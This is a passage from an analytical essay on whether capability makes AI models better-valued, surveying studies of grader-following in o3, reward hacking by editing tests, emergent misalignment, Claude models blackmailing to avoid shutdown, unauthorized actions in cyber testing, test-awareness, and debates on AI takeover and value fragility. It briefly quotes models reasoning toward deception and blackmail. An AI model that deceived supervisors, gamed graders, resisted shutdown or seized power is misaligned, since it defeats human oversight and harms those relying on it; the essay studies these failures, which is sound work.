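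The ten-to-one figure can come from a strong bias toward Japanese lives, or from a mild bias in a model that barely responds to the number of lives, which would be a different moral failing. The researchers fitted the utility of *N* lives with the curve *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*, where *a* measures how strongly utility responds to the number of lives. If *a* is the same for both countries, one Japanese life balances e^(*d*/*a*) American lives, where *d* is the gap between the two values of *b*. A gap of 2.3 with *a* = 1 gives about ten, but so does a gap of 0.23 with *a* = 0.1. If the variances of the two utilities add up to 1, a model choosing between one Japanese life and one American life would favor the Japanese life about 99% of the time in the first case and about 59% in the second.

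### Following the grader

Mazeika and colleagues compared finished models from different companies. Those models differ in much more than capability, so a study of one model at different stages of its training gives better evidence of how capability relates to values.

Reinforcement learning depends on a grader, the process that scores a model's answers. A model can learn to do its task well, or it can learn to work out what the grader rewards and produce that. Both kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

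In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to test whether a model follows what its grader rewards or what its developer wants. They made two copies each of an early and a late snapshot of OpenAI's o3, both from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. They then trained each copy on a large set of invented documents. In each pair, one copy was taught that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task by any means, while OpenAI's leaders insist on honesty. The other was taught that the grader rewards honesty, while the leaders want the task finished by any means.

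Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and was then tempted to break the promise to finish the task. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which it broke its promise.

| Snapshot of o3 | Learned that the grader rewards finishing | Learned that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

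Learning that the grader rewards finishing, compared with learning the reverse, roughly doubled the early snapshot's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late snapshot's odds by about 68. The late snapshot was the least honest in the table after learning that the grader rewards finishing, and the most honest after learning the reverse. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar pattern.

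The researchers also used purely stylistic choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Over four snapshots and 14 coding tests, the grader's preferences gained influence relative to the preferences of users and OpenAI's leaders and the requirements of an invented European law. The balance among the other three changed comparatively little.

Someone who trusts intelligence should find this disappointing. As o3 became more capable, its honesty depended more on what it thought the grader would reward. But the training that made o3 more capable also rewarded it for satisfying graders, so the experiment didn't hold its training in values fixed. Højmark and colleagues studied one training run, mostly with short programming tasks, and their documents may have changed the models in unintended ways. Both early copies broke promises less often than the snapshot did before training on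 any documents, perhaps because the documents discussed honesty so much. The table therefore can't show whether o3 was more honest early in its training.

### Bad habits spread, and so do good ones

Højmark and colleagues also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained on coding problems until they learned to cheat by editing the tests that checked their work. Changing which of two coding styles the grader supposedly preferred shifted the style of the model gpt-oss-120b by an average of 33 percentage points before this training and 86 points after it. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the shift grew from 2 points to 15. The invented documents contained no reference to the cheating, so the models had probably learned something broader than a trick for passing tests.

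Researchers call it *emergent misalignment* when narrow training in bad behavior spreads to other behavior. In an example from 凤凰网's *OpenAI新论文* (2026), a Chinese news article, a model trained to write insecure code becomes more likely to deceive people, flatter them or give them harmful advice on other subjects.

Such a model has presumably read a great deal about why deception is wrong, but this knowledge doesn't stop the spread. The result is also a problem for Yudkowsky's examples of minds that lack a single human value. If a model's values tend to go right or wrong together, a mind that lacks only boredom may be unlikely to arise by accident. A mind that is bad in many ways at once would be more likely, and hardly less worrying.

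Researchers at OpenAI asked whether good behavior spreads in the same way. According to 凤凰网, they trained one model on the standard mix of reinforcement learning tasks. For another, they replaced 5% of the mix with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, in twelve fields including medicine and law. Both models used the same amount of computing, so any difference between them has to come from the content of the training. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reports that the change improved results on several tests of alignment.

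Samyani and Jozdien repeated the experiment with their own data. On the open model GPT-OSS-20B, the good traits carried over to fields the training didn't cover, and the model was better at resisting prompts that told it to play a harmful character. They got much weaker results with other models. They suspect their data wasn't good enough for those models and that newer models had less room to improve.

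Good and bad traits can both spread, and what developers reward seems to determine which ones do. A deep atheist would expect this. Someone who trusts intelligence should expect good traits to spread more easily than bad ones in capable models, but neither experiment was designed to test this.

### Teaching a model reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) addresses a known failure of Anthropic's Claude models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across scenarios that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

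The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, which lowered the rate only to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

In the most efficient training data, a user rather than the AI faced an ethical problem, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data worked as well on the test as 85 million tokens of scenarios modeled on the test, and did better on a broader audit of the model's behavior. The quality of the advice was crucial. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should think and act. When the researchers skipped this step, the rate was 19%, hardly better than with no extra training.

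Reasons taught more than examples did, which may encourage people who think that understanding morality leads a mind to act on it. But these were all reasons for behaving well. A model might learn just as readily from eloquent reasons for behaving badly, and the experiment would have to include some to test this. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model's values depend a lot on which documents it is trained on. They gave two models identical alignment training, but first trained them on documents about different specifications, which are a developer's written descriptions of how a model should behave. The two models could end up with different values.

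Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, has been less optimistic about alignment training. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it often carries over poorly to new situations, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behavior only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues also found this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the test. It almost never blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had never trained on such scenarios. Some alignment training does carry over well, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale to more capable models.

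More recent models have also misbehaved on real computer systems. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude models had taken unauthorized actions during cybersecurity testing. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the causes included poor operational security, motivated reasoning by the models, and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards. A few incidents, with no count of the runs in which nothing went wrong, can't show whether more capable models misbehave more often.

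### Knowing what is right and doing it

A model has a moral concept if it can apply the concept correctly, for instance by picking out the lie in a story and explaining what is wrong with it. Researchers can test this just by asking the model questions. To test whether the concept also changes what the model does, they have to observe it when being honest would mean giving up something it otherwise pursues.

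In one run, the late snapshot of o3 recalled that OpenAI's leaders forbid broken commitments, then wrote, "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor. Let's implement." It promised not to use the tool and then used it. Claude models that chose blackmail often reasoned similarly. One noted that its plan "could be considered blackmail" and went ahead because the stakes were high.

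These models resemble Dung's professor, who is unmoved by her own ethics papers. The transcripts don't show how often this happens, because the researchers picked them as vivid examples. A model's written reasoning can also differ from what drives its choice. The paired copies of o3 give better evidence, because the comparison depends only on what the copies did.

Knowledge and conduct can also improve together. Kutasov and colleagues trained several experimental models on documents about Claude's constitution, and those that recalled it more accurately also blackmailed less. But the documents were meant to teach both the constitution's content and the habit of following it, so the correlation doesn't show that knowledge produced the good behavior. What the models said they believed also still differed somewhat from what they said Claude believes.

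### Why good conduct proves little about intelligence

Claude Opus 4.5 is more capable than Claude Opus 4, and it behaves perfectly in the blackmail tests. Anthropic overhauled its safety training between the two models, and that alone could explain the improvement, so the results don't show that the model behaves better because it is more intelligent.

Suppose someone who trusts intelligence would have put the chance of such an improvement at 90%, and a deep atheist who knew about the new training would have put it at 80%. Someone undecided between the two attitudes should then move from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53%, in favor of trust in intelligence. They shouldn't repeat this update for each of a hundred more improvements with the same explanation, because those wouldn't be independent evidence.

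Before any safety training, a language model has learned from an enormous number of moral arguments, apologies, laws and letters of complaint, so if it acts decently, it may be imitating decent people. It has also learned from science fiction about treacherous machines. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude, perhaps because the model then fell back on how AIs behave in stories. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%.

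Training can change a model's conduct with little or no change in its capability. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods to reduce ten failures, including deception and flattery. Each agent trained the target model for about half an hour on a single chip. The best methods reduced all ten failures and largely preserved general capability. The evaluation relied partly on public benchmarks, which cover only failures people already know how to measure.

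Bad conduct can have equally mundane origins. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied blackmail by a version of Google's Gemini in the same kind of contrived scenario. They traced it largely to the "teacher", another model whose answers were used as training examples. For some small sets of prompts, using a different teacher removed the blackmail, but deleting the prompts did not.

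Capable models are also harder to test because they may notice that a scenario is artificial and behave well for that reason. When Højmark and colleagues told models in a prompt what users and graders preferred, some treated the conflict as a test and chose the answer they thought would look good. This is one reason the researchers used training documents instead. Lindsey adds that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so researchers learn less from reading their reasoning.

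Good conduct is still some evidence about AI successors. Someone estimating the value of a future run by AIs like Claude wants to know what those AIs care about, and decent values are just as good if they come from training. But if training produced them, nobody should expect them in a carelessly trained AI, however intelligent.

### An experiment that would separate the attitudes

To test the two attitudes against each other, researchers would have to vary capability while holding training in values fixed. They could build small and large models from the same text and divide the models of each size among three groups. They would train the first group in good values, give the second no training in values, and train the third equally skillfully in bad values, such as cheating whenever it is advantageous. Every model in a group would see the same documents, examples and rewards.

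The figures below are invented. They give the share of tests in which a model misbehaves.

| Training in values | Small model | Large model, if intelligence improves values | Large model, if it only serves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| None | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Bad | 60% | 30% | 80% |

Both attitudes can predict that well-trained models will behave better as they become more capable, since a more capable model may learn better from its training. Companies mostly sell well-trained models, so the good behavior of these models is weak evidence for either attitude. Badly trained models would be the most informative. If intelligence leads minds to the good, large models should partly overcome bad training, and models should move toward good conduct as they grow, whatever their training. If it doesn't, models with different training should behave less alike as they grow.

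The group without training in values would be hard to create, because human writing already expresses values. Researchers could vary the writing too, as Li and colleagues did with the documents their models read. They would also have to increase capability without rewarding models for pleasing a grader, or they would repeat the problem with o3. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) could help them check, because it offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

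A cheaper version of the experiment would vary how long a single trained model reasons before it acts, so that training is the same in every condition. If the model behaved better with more time, even after being trained to have bad values and in tests it didn't recognize as tests, that would be some evidence for trust in intelligence. It would be weaker evidence than the full experiment could give, because thinking longer isn't the same as being more intelligent.

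Someone could still argue that intelligence leads to goodness only far above the human level. No experiment on today's models could refute that claim, nor could their good behavior support it.

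## Whether the distrust applies to humans too

Somebody or something will shape the future, so a person who doesn't trust intelligence by itself has to decide who or what to trust instead. Yudkowsky trusts human values, but Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, doubts that future humans deserve much more trust than future AIs.

### Hanson's charge

In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), Hanson argues that recent advances have triggered an instinctive fear of the "other", so people now compare future AIs to invading aliens. He thinks this is a mistake because AIs will be "literally our descendants". By a person's "genes" he means whatever codes for their behavior and that of their descendants, and he says most human genes in this sense have been cultural for at least ten thousand years. Developers are giving AIs human tendencies such as laughter, friendship and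 a regard for law, and he expects those AIs to pass them on to the AIs they help build. He calls an instinct to fight AIs "a huge evolutionary mistake" because natural selection favors creatures that favor their descendants, even very strange ones.

But the fact that natural selection favors something doesn't mean anyone should want it. Selection also works against people who use contraception, and few of them see this as a reason to stop. Hanson's claim about inheritance matters more, but it could be false. If AIs didn't pick up friendship or respect for law, they would inherit little from us and would hardly be our descendants, even by his definition.

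Hanson has a stronger argument that doesn't depend on AI. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear Of Future*, a 2023 blog post, he assumes that human cultures are very flexible, that over the past 100,000 years they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. At fifty times today's rate, twenty years would bring a thousand years' worth of cultural change. People could then live to see descendants who were more powerful than they were and had very different values, or in his terms, were "unaligned".

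Hanson says that most people who responded to him worried far more about unaligned AIs than about unaligned humans. They presumed that humans must share more of their values, but couldn't say much about why. One reader complained that he had skipped over an important difference, that all humans die in the AI scenario. Hanson does ask readers in his post how sure they are that human descendants, after so much change, wouldn't kill earlier generations too.

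According to Carlsmith, people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone and more likely to have values that would leave the future worthless. Hanson denies both, and if he is right, the extra fear is just favoritism toward one's own group. Carlsmith replies that some differences do justify fear, and that it isn't bigotry to fear a man who likes to murder. He also thinks Hanson gives too little argument for his optimism about AIs. Training AIs to do human jobs doesn't guarantee that they will have human values, and the laws that now protect people may not restrain AIs that hold most of the power.

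Carlsmith takes the point about future humans more seriously. If human values, left alone, would drift until the future was worthless by our standards, then someone who cares about the future seems to have a reason to control the values of future *people*, which sounds tyrannical. Hanson points out that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't force their values on us. Carlsmith answers that almost anyone is glad to have the values they ended up with, and that creatures who loved suffering would be glad we hadn't interfered with theirs.

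Carlsmith thinks it is better to ask whether the *Greeks* would be glad, after reflection, that they hadn't controlled us. Aristotle defended slavery. If good arguments would have changed his mind, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. But Hanson can't use this answer, because he thinks reasoning has little to do with how values change. On his account, the Greeks might be horrified by us however long they reflected, and we might be horrified by our descendants.

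Aligning AI wouldn't remove this problem. According to a summary of Hanson's position in *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, AIs aligned only as well as humans are would still change their values, and faster. Hanson worries that people might respond by imposing such strict controls that humanity doesn't settle other stars for a billion years.

### An even deeper atheism

*If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025) paraphrases a core argument from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk: knowing that natural selection or training produced a mind tells you little about what that mind will want in other circumstances. Natural selection produced human minds, so the argument seems to apply to us too.

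Carlsmith had already followed this thought to its end in *An even deeper atheism*. With its steps written out, Carlsmith's argument runs as follows:

1. Someone or something will optimize the future extremely hard.
2. Under such optimization, even slightly wrong values lead to a nearly worthless future.
3. Reflection doesn't bring minds with different starting points to the same values.
4. Other people's values differ at least slightly from mine.
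5. So a future optimized by anyone else would be nearly worthless to me.
6. My own values will change too, so I can't trust my future self either.

The second step is the fragility of value, and the third is what many antirealists expect. Carlsmith jokes that a book, a documentary, falling in love or indigestion could change a person's values enough to ruin everything. The only safe dictator would then be "this precise person-moment", which would have passed before anyone could hand over power.

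His best example is a split among people who agree about almost everything. Classical utilitarians with enough power might fill the universe with hedonium, or pleasure-producing matter, but they could divide into factions over which pleasure is best, with one wanting hedonium-1 and another hedonium-2. If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, each faction would regard the other's universe as little better than one full of paperclips.

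Yudkowsky gives endlessly repeated bliss as an example of a ruined future, but Carlsmith has friends who would be happy with it. Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, resemble classical utilitarians in most ways and often belong to the same circles. With unlimited power, though, classical utilitarians would want a universe full of bliss, while negative utilitarians would settle for an empty one. The blogger Scott Alexander compares moral theories to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city, where passengers can take any of them, but then separate and end far apart.

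Yudkowsky's reason for expecting AIs to go astray also applies to people. Reality corrects false beliefs. An engineer with the wrong theory of bridges will see one fall down, but nothing similar corrects an ultimate goal. Soares expects the first AI minds to be messy tangles of impulses, and thinks their final goals will depend on how those tangles happen to resolve. Carlsmith points out that human minds are messy tangles too.

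Neither he nor Yudkowsky accepts the conclusion that everyone else is as bad as a paperclip maker. The argument is useful because anyone who uses its first three steps against AI has to explain why those steps don't also count against humans.

A simple numerical example shows what such an explanation would need. Suppose that a mind whose values lie at a distance *d* from mine creates a future that keeps a share e^(−*kd*) of the value I could have had, where *k* measures how fragile value is. Take invented distances of 0.1 for my future self, 1 for another person and 10 for a misaligned AI.

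| Fragility (*k*) | My future self | Another person | Misaligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 95% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 61% | 0.7% | almost 0 |

Even the AI does fairly well if fragility is low, and other people are nearly as disastrous as the AI if it is high. The AI's future is almost worthless while another person's keeps most of its value only in the middle row, which assumes that value is moderately fragile and that humans are much closer to one another than to AIs. Both assumptions may be true, but Yudkowsky's general argument for fragility doesn't establish either of them.

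### Places to stop

The most natural reason to exempt humans from the distrust is that they share bodies, genes and brain structure and grow up in human societies, while AIs have no human body or childhood. Carlsmith accepts these similarities but says nobody has shown that they are enough to justify the exemption. The argument from extremal Goodhart, that a proxy stops tracking the real goal under hard optimization, also applies to small differences.

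Developers train AIs on an enormous record of human culture. If people's values are close to each other mainly because of upbringing, this training should bring AIs' values somewhat closer to ours, but it will help very little if the main cause is bodies and brain chemistry. Carlsmith also suggests that if small differences between people turn out not to ruin an optimized future, that is some evidence about how much the differences between people and some kinds of AI would matter.

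Another possibility is that humans would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient hypothesis that nobody has yet defended, and says that atheists who are quick to accuse others of wishful thinking should be suspicious of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt it for the reasons given earlier, and think anything strong enough to make humans converge should influence AIs too.

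People's selfish wants might also run out, so someone who owned a galaxy might satisfy all of them and give the rest away. Suppose spending *x* units on your own comfort is worth 100 × ln(*x*) to you, and each unit given to charity is worth 1. You will spend 100 units on comfort, because after that another unit spent on comfort is worth less to you than a unit given away. You will therefore give away 90% if you have 1,000 units and 99.99% if you have a million.

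That result no longer holds if you also want monuments to yourself and value each unit spent on them at 1.1. You will then spend about 91 units on comfort, everything else on monuments, and nothing on charity. As MacAskill and Moorhouse explain in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, very rich people will spend most of their additional wealth on whichever desire is slowest to be satisfied, and that desire may be selfish. They estimate that billionaires, who own about $16 trillion between them, could expect an income of $800 billion a year and give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that income. But no billionaire has ever been rich enough to run out of things to buy, as someone who owned galaxies might.

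Limited wants would help with AIs too. An AI content with one warehouse of paperclips could leave the rest of the universe alone, and Carlsmith asks why developers couldn't build such AIs. One difficulty is that the AI might still seize a great deal of power to protect its warehouse.

When some wants are limited, trade can largely replace agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine that most people want a pleasant, ordinary utopia while a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Trade helps much less when every group wants to use all the galaxies in its own way. If a thousand factions of utilitarians divided the universe equally, each would get about a thousandth of the value it hoped for. Any faction could also threaten to create something the others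 hated, and even a few such threats, if carried out, could destroy much of the future's value.

### If nobody optimizes the whole future

The last way to stop the argument is to reject its first step. Carlsmith thinks much of the trouble comes from imagining that *any* agent becomes a dictator, works out exactly what it wants and rearranges every galaxy to match, which would be frightening whoever did it. Societies have always managed without everyone sharing the same goals, partly because checks and balances mean that people seldom have to trust one another with absolute power.

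A commenter on Carlsmith's essay concluded from this that adding powerful beings with different values, such as AIs, would not necessarily make things worse for us. If it always did, ordinary population growth would be bad for us too, yet it is doubtful that a person would be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion, despite having a larger share of the power. The commenter added that things could still go badly if AIs were warlike or formed a natural coalition against humans. A reader responding to Carlsmith's essay on Hanson argued that AIs might not form such a coalition. The reader compared them to clever people, who could in principle unite and defeat everyone else but don't, because they don't see themselves as a group with common interests.

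A balance of power protects only those who have some power. Carlsmith imagines a society of AIs in which some maximize staples and others thumbtacks. They might bargain successfully with one another, while humans might have nothing to offer any of them. He also thinks AI could upset the balances of power people now rely on. A future without a dictator could therefore make both humans and AIs less dangerous, but it would still need some powerful agents who cared about good things.

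Of these four stopping points, only shared biology clearly favors humans over AIs. The others depend on how a mind reasons, how much it wants and how much power it has. An analyst who uses them to defend humans should also rate at least some AI-run futures more highly.

### A lower human benchmark

If other people's values could ruin the future, a future under human control is worth less than its supporters assume. MacAskill's estimates show how uncertain its value is. In his 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. After encountering some of the arguments in *Convergence and Compromise*, he raised this to nearly 10%. Further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%, according to Forethought's essay.

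The arguments made him *more* optimistic about the future, partly because people with different values might trade. But this is one person's rough estimate, which changed by a factor of five to ten in a few years, and other people could reasonably set the human benchmark much higher or lower.

A low benchmark might seem to be a reason to take power for oneself. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider someone with a billionth of the world's power, in a world where minds with different values never converge. They suppose the future is on track to be worth a hundred-millionth of what it would be worth if that person ruled everything. If the person increased their power a hundredfold, that fraction would rise to a millionth.

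They compare this with a world where humans, aliens and AIs do broadly converge. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving in that world and, if it survives, would on average achieve 10% of the possible value. Raising the chance of survival by a thousandth of a percentage point would then add 0.00001 × 0.1, also a millionth of the possible value. They think a person who devoted their life to the problem could add more than that. So unless someone is sure that minds never converge, working to make the future better for everyone looks more valuable than grabbing power.

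### One human dictator or AI rulers

The gap between humans and AIs narrows further when the human is a dictator. In 2025 the researcher Tom Davidson compared an AI takeover with one by a single human who uses AI to seize the world. He thinks the human takeover could plausibly be worse.

Davidson first compares ordinary humans with ordinary AIs. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still gain from both. Developers, by contrast, try to reward AIs for being helpful, honest and kind, and can watch them much more closely than society watches people. Davidson finds current models nicer, more patient and more honest than most humans. He expects AIs of roughly human ability to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

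But the comparison has to be between an AI and the kind of human who would take over the world. Such a person is probably far more ruthless than average and might also be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson thinks is less likely in an AI. He adds that humans are less competent and could make terrible mistakes when handling threats or dangerous technology, though a dictator could avoid some of them by following AI advice.

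He also lists several points on the other side:

- A takeover would show that the AI's training had gone wrong, perhaps including the part meant to give it good values.
- People know much less about what AIs will want than about what humans want. Most humans, even bad ones, value things like friendship, love and games, whereas an AI might want something wholly alien.
- Future AIs may get much less training in kindness and much more in completing tasks for automatic rewards. They might care about tidy code and finishing on time, and use the galaxies for something pointless.
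- Ruthless people often do harm to get ahead. A dictator with unlimited wealth would have less reason to.

Even if AIs have better values than humans on average, greater uncertainty about them can mean that the AIs that would seize power have worse values than the humans who would. Suppose the average human scores 1 for values and the average AI scores 2, where higher is better. The scores follow bell curves with standard deviations of 1 for humans and 4 for AIs, and only those who score below 0 would seize power. The humans who did so would average about −0.5 and the AIs about −2.6.

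Davidson thinks this picture is misleading, because whether an AI takes over depends mostly on whether it respects rules, such as not deceiving people and accepting correction. An AI could break those rules and still have kind aims. If an AI's obedience had nothing to do with its aims, its average score would stay at 2 even after a takeover. But the two are probably partly linked. Emergent misalignment, in which training a model to behave badly in one narrow area makes it behave badly in others, suggests that good traits tend to occur together, as do bad ones. That would make a takeover stronger evidence of bad aims than Davidson allows.

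Davidson leaned toward preferring the AI, even if it had taken over. One reader of the same arguments thought a human takeover would probably be better, though with a lot of uncertainty. The answer depends heavily on training, and the experiments in which o3 increasingly followed its grader give some support to Davidson's worry about automatic rewards. His comparison also isn't evidence against a free society keeping control of AI, since a single dictator is one of the worst forms that human control could take.

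### Distrust without domination

Carlsmith himself shares much of the distrust but rejects the wish to control everything. In *Loving a world you don't trust*, the last essay of the series that introduced deep atheism, he says he is quite sympathetic to deep atheism's view of how far nature and bare intelligence can be trusted. Antirealism is his best guess, but he wants humanity to be able to notice and respond if some kind of realism is true. He prefers to judge case by case how far to trust something, and expects priors to matter less as evidence comes in.

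He doesn't think distrusting something settles how to treat it. A parent wouldn't let a five-year-old manage the family's money but still loves the child. A hiker can carry bear spray and still see a bear as more than a threat. He borrows the psychologist Erich Fromm's distinction between love that depends on meeting a standard and love that stays loyal through failure. Parents who love in these different ways can make the same predictions about a child. In the same way, two people could agree on the chance that an AI will betray them and still disagree about whether to treat it with cruelty or respect.

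Carlsmith sets limits on this gentleness. He warns against finding something sacred in every natural horror, and is glad that people wiped out smallpox. He is just as wary of assuming that an unfamiliar mind is harmless. The first essay in the series argues that AIs would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than we are, and Carlsmith compares the danger to the one chimpanzees would face if they invented humans.

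He adds that a paperclip maker is bad not only because of its goal but also because it kills people, steals and overthrows governments. A machine that wanted to fill the universe with perfectly happy people might do all of this too, because the people now alive are made of atoms that it could arrange into happier ones. A human who would do the same for a better goal is dangerous for the same reason.

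This is the theme of his essay *Being nicer than Clippy*, named after the imaginary paperclip maker. In his 2024 lecture, Carlsmith described three habits that humans have developed for living with people whose values they don't share:

- **Niceness** means giving some direct weight to what others want.
- **Liberalism** means tolerating ways of life that you wouldn't choose.
- **Boundaries** mark out what belongs to whom.

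If your neighbor spends every weekend listening to noise music, you might think they could be having a much better time, but that doesn't give you the right to reorganize their backyard. You may step in if they start torturing someone there.

Tolerance could keep distrust from extending to everyone but oneself. A tolerant person with great power would leave others room to live by their own values, so people with different values wouldn't lose everything. The same would be true of a tolerant AI, which makes tolerance a promising thing to teach AIs. But tolerance might be as fragile as any other value. For example, an AI with a slightly wrong idea of a boundary could respect property and still let people starve.

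Carlsmith also applies these norms to how people shape other minds. It is acceptable to change someone's values through rational debate but not through brainwashing. He thinks developers already do things to AIs that would be totally unacceptable if done to humans, and that AIs may one day be moral patients with serious claims against such treatment. He still considers some deliberate influence on future values permissible. To adapt his example, someone who diverts a falling boulder so that it causes a kind person to be created rather than a cruel one hasn't brainwashed anybody.

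He took a similar view in his interview in Faggella's series on worthy successors. According to Faggella, he described the successor as a civilization guided toward greater wisdom rather than as a single entity, and treated AI as a set of tools that could help people think more clearly and become better philosophers. On this view, nobody would have to trust one mind, human or artificial, with everything.

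It is much less clear how such a civilization would stay in control of its tools. Norms of tolerance developed among people who could usually hurt or help one another, but AIs might become so powerful that they had nothing to fear or gain from us. Carlsmith accepts that good agents need enough power to protect themselves, though he denies that they need to rule.

He also warns against dwelling on how much we would like a universe that some agent had optimized as hard as it could, because doing so makes almost everyone look like an enemy. He still thinks a great many humans would create a far better universe than one full of paperclips. People deciding how much to give up to prevent an AI takeover can't entirely avoid comparing such universes, since their decision depends partly on how bad they expect the future to be if an AI controls it.

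## What analysts have said a misaligned AI future would be worth

People who follow AI risk often ask each other for a "p(doom)", the probability that AI ends in disaster. John David Pressman complains in *Varieties of Doom* (2025) that the phrase never matched any specific belief he held. In private he would sometimes answer 12%, but warn that "doom" combined several concepts. He disagrees with the many people who treat anyone above 10% as a "doomer" on the theory that so high a number leaves no doubt about what to do. He describes doom as a distribution over many outcomes.

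A probability of doom also doesn't show how much somebody expects to lose. Suppose two people both put the chance of an AI takeover at 12%. The first thinks any takeover would destroy all the value of the future. The second thinks half of takeovers would do so and half would lead to an AI civilization 80% as good as the human one. The first expects to lose 12% of the value of a human-run future. The second expects to lose 0.12 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2), or about 7%.

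### Soares's seven kinds of future

In 2022 Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, sorted possible futures into seven categories. Rob Bensinger, who helped him write up his views, devised many of the distinctions. The categories apply to all the space that Earth's descendants could reach before meeting a cosmic horizon or well-defended aliens.

- **Strong Utopia** realizes at least 95% of the future's potential value.
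- **Weak Utopia** falls short of that, but is at least as good as filling space with splendid, merely human civilizations in which far fewer bad things happen for no reason.
- **Pretty Good** is at least as good as filling space with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
- **Conscious Meh** is worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, and contains a lot of conscious experience.
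- **Unconscious Meh** is the same with little or no consciousness, as when an AI turns everything into microscopic paperclips.
- **Weak Dystopia** is worse than an empty universe.
- **Strong Dystopia** is about as bad as physics allows.

Soares gave odds for several scenarios, but warned that they were off-the-cuff and that he might find them inconsistent if he thought longer. In two of the scenarios, humans never build superintelligence. The table converts his odds to percentages and leaves out Strong Dystopia, which he thought had almost no chance in any scenario.

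| Humans without superintelligence | Strong Utopia | Weak Utopia | Pretty Good | Conscious Meh | Unconscious Meh | Weak Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If no aliens interfere | 14% | 68% | 3% | 7% | 7% | 1% |
| If aliens may interfere | 3% | 15% | 21% | 15% | 42% | 3% |

The second row is much worse because Soares expects aliens to evolve fairly often. He gives humans without superintelligence only a 20% chance of keeping control of their part of space, a 50% chance of being overpowered by evolved aliens, and a 30% chance of being overpowered by an AI that escaped its alien makers.

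Soares is highly confident that a misaligned superintelligence built by humans would result in Unconscious Meh. He is more hopeful about aliens who keep control of their own AI. If alien-built misaligned AI almost never produces a Pretty Good future, the table implies that he gives these aliens about a 40% chance of producing one, because the 21% in the second row has to equal 0.2 × 3% plus half of that chance.

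He therefore ranks a random alien species well above a misaligned AI, and humans above both. He expects evolved creatures to share more with us than trained machines do, because we evolved too. This overlap also makes very bad alien futures more likely, since a creature that cares about consciousness can create conscious beings that suffer, but he guesses that the overlap helps on balance.

Soares has relatively high expectations of humanity. Even without superintelligence, he gives it a 14% chance of Strong Utopia if nobody interferes, which alone has an expected value of at least 0.14 × 0.95, or about 13%. That exceeds the 5% to 10% that MacAskill expects from a surviving humanity, and Soares thinks humans with well-aimed superintelligence would do far better. He calls himself unusually uncynical about people and says that, unless someone else killed us, "we'd probably do fine". So his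 view that a takeover would be an immense loss rests on trust in humans as well as distrust of AI.

### Why he welcomes strange minds but expects none

Soares thinks the best future would probably look unrecognizably alien, and he doesn't want to preserve humanity as it is. He thinks machines can be people and that digital people deserve the same respect as biological ones. He looks forward to building conscious minds with desires unlike ours. He imagines befriending a species of ant-people who would happily lay eggs in our corpses if our defenses slipped. Humans would find the ants charming and make cartoons about them, though the ants would never return the affection.

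Soares places a low value on misaligned AI largely because he thinks powerful optimization doesn't require consciousness. He imagines a time machine that performs a random series of actions, checks whether the universe is full of paperclips, and resets time if it isn't. Eventually it finds a series that works. The machine does no planning or thinking, but from outside it seems to plan brilliantly, because the only history that remains is one in which paperclip factories overcame every obstacle.

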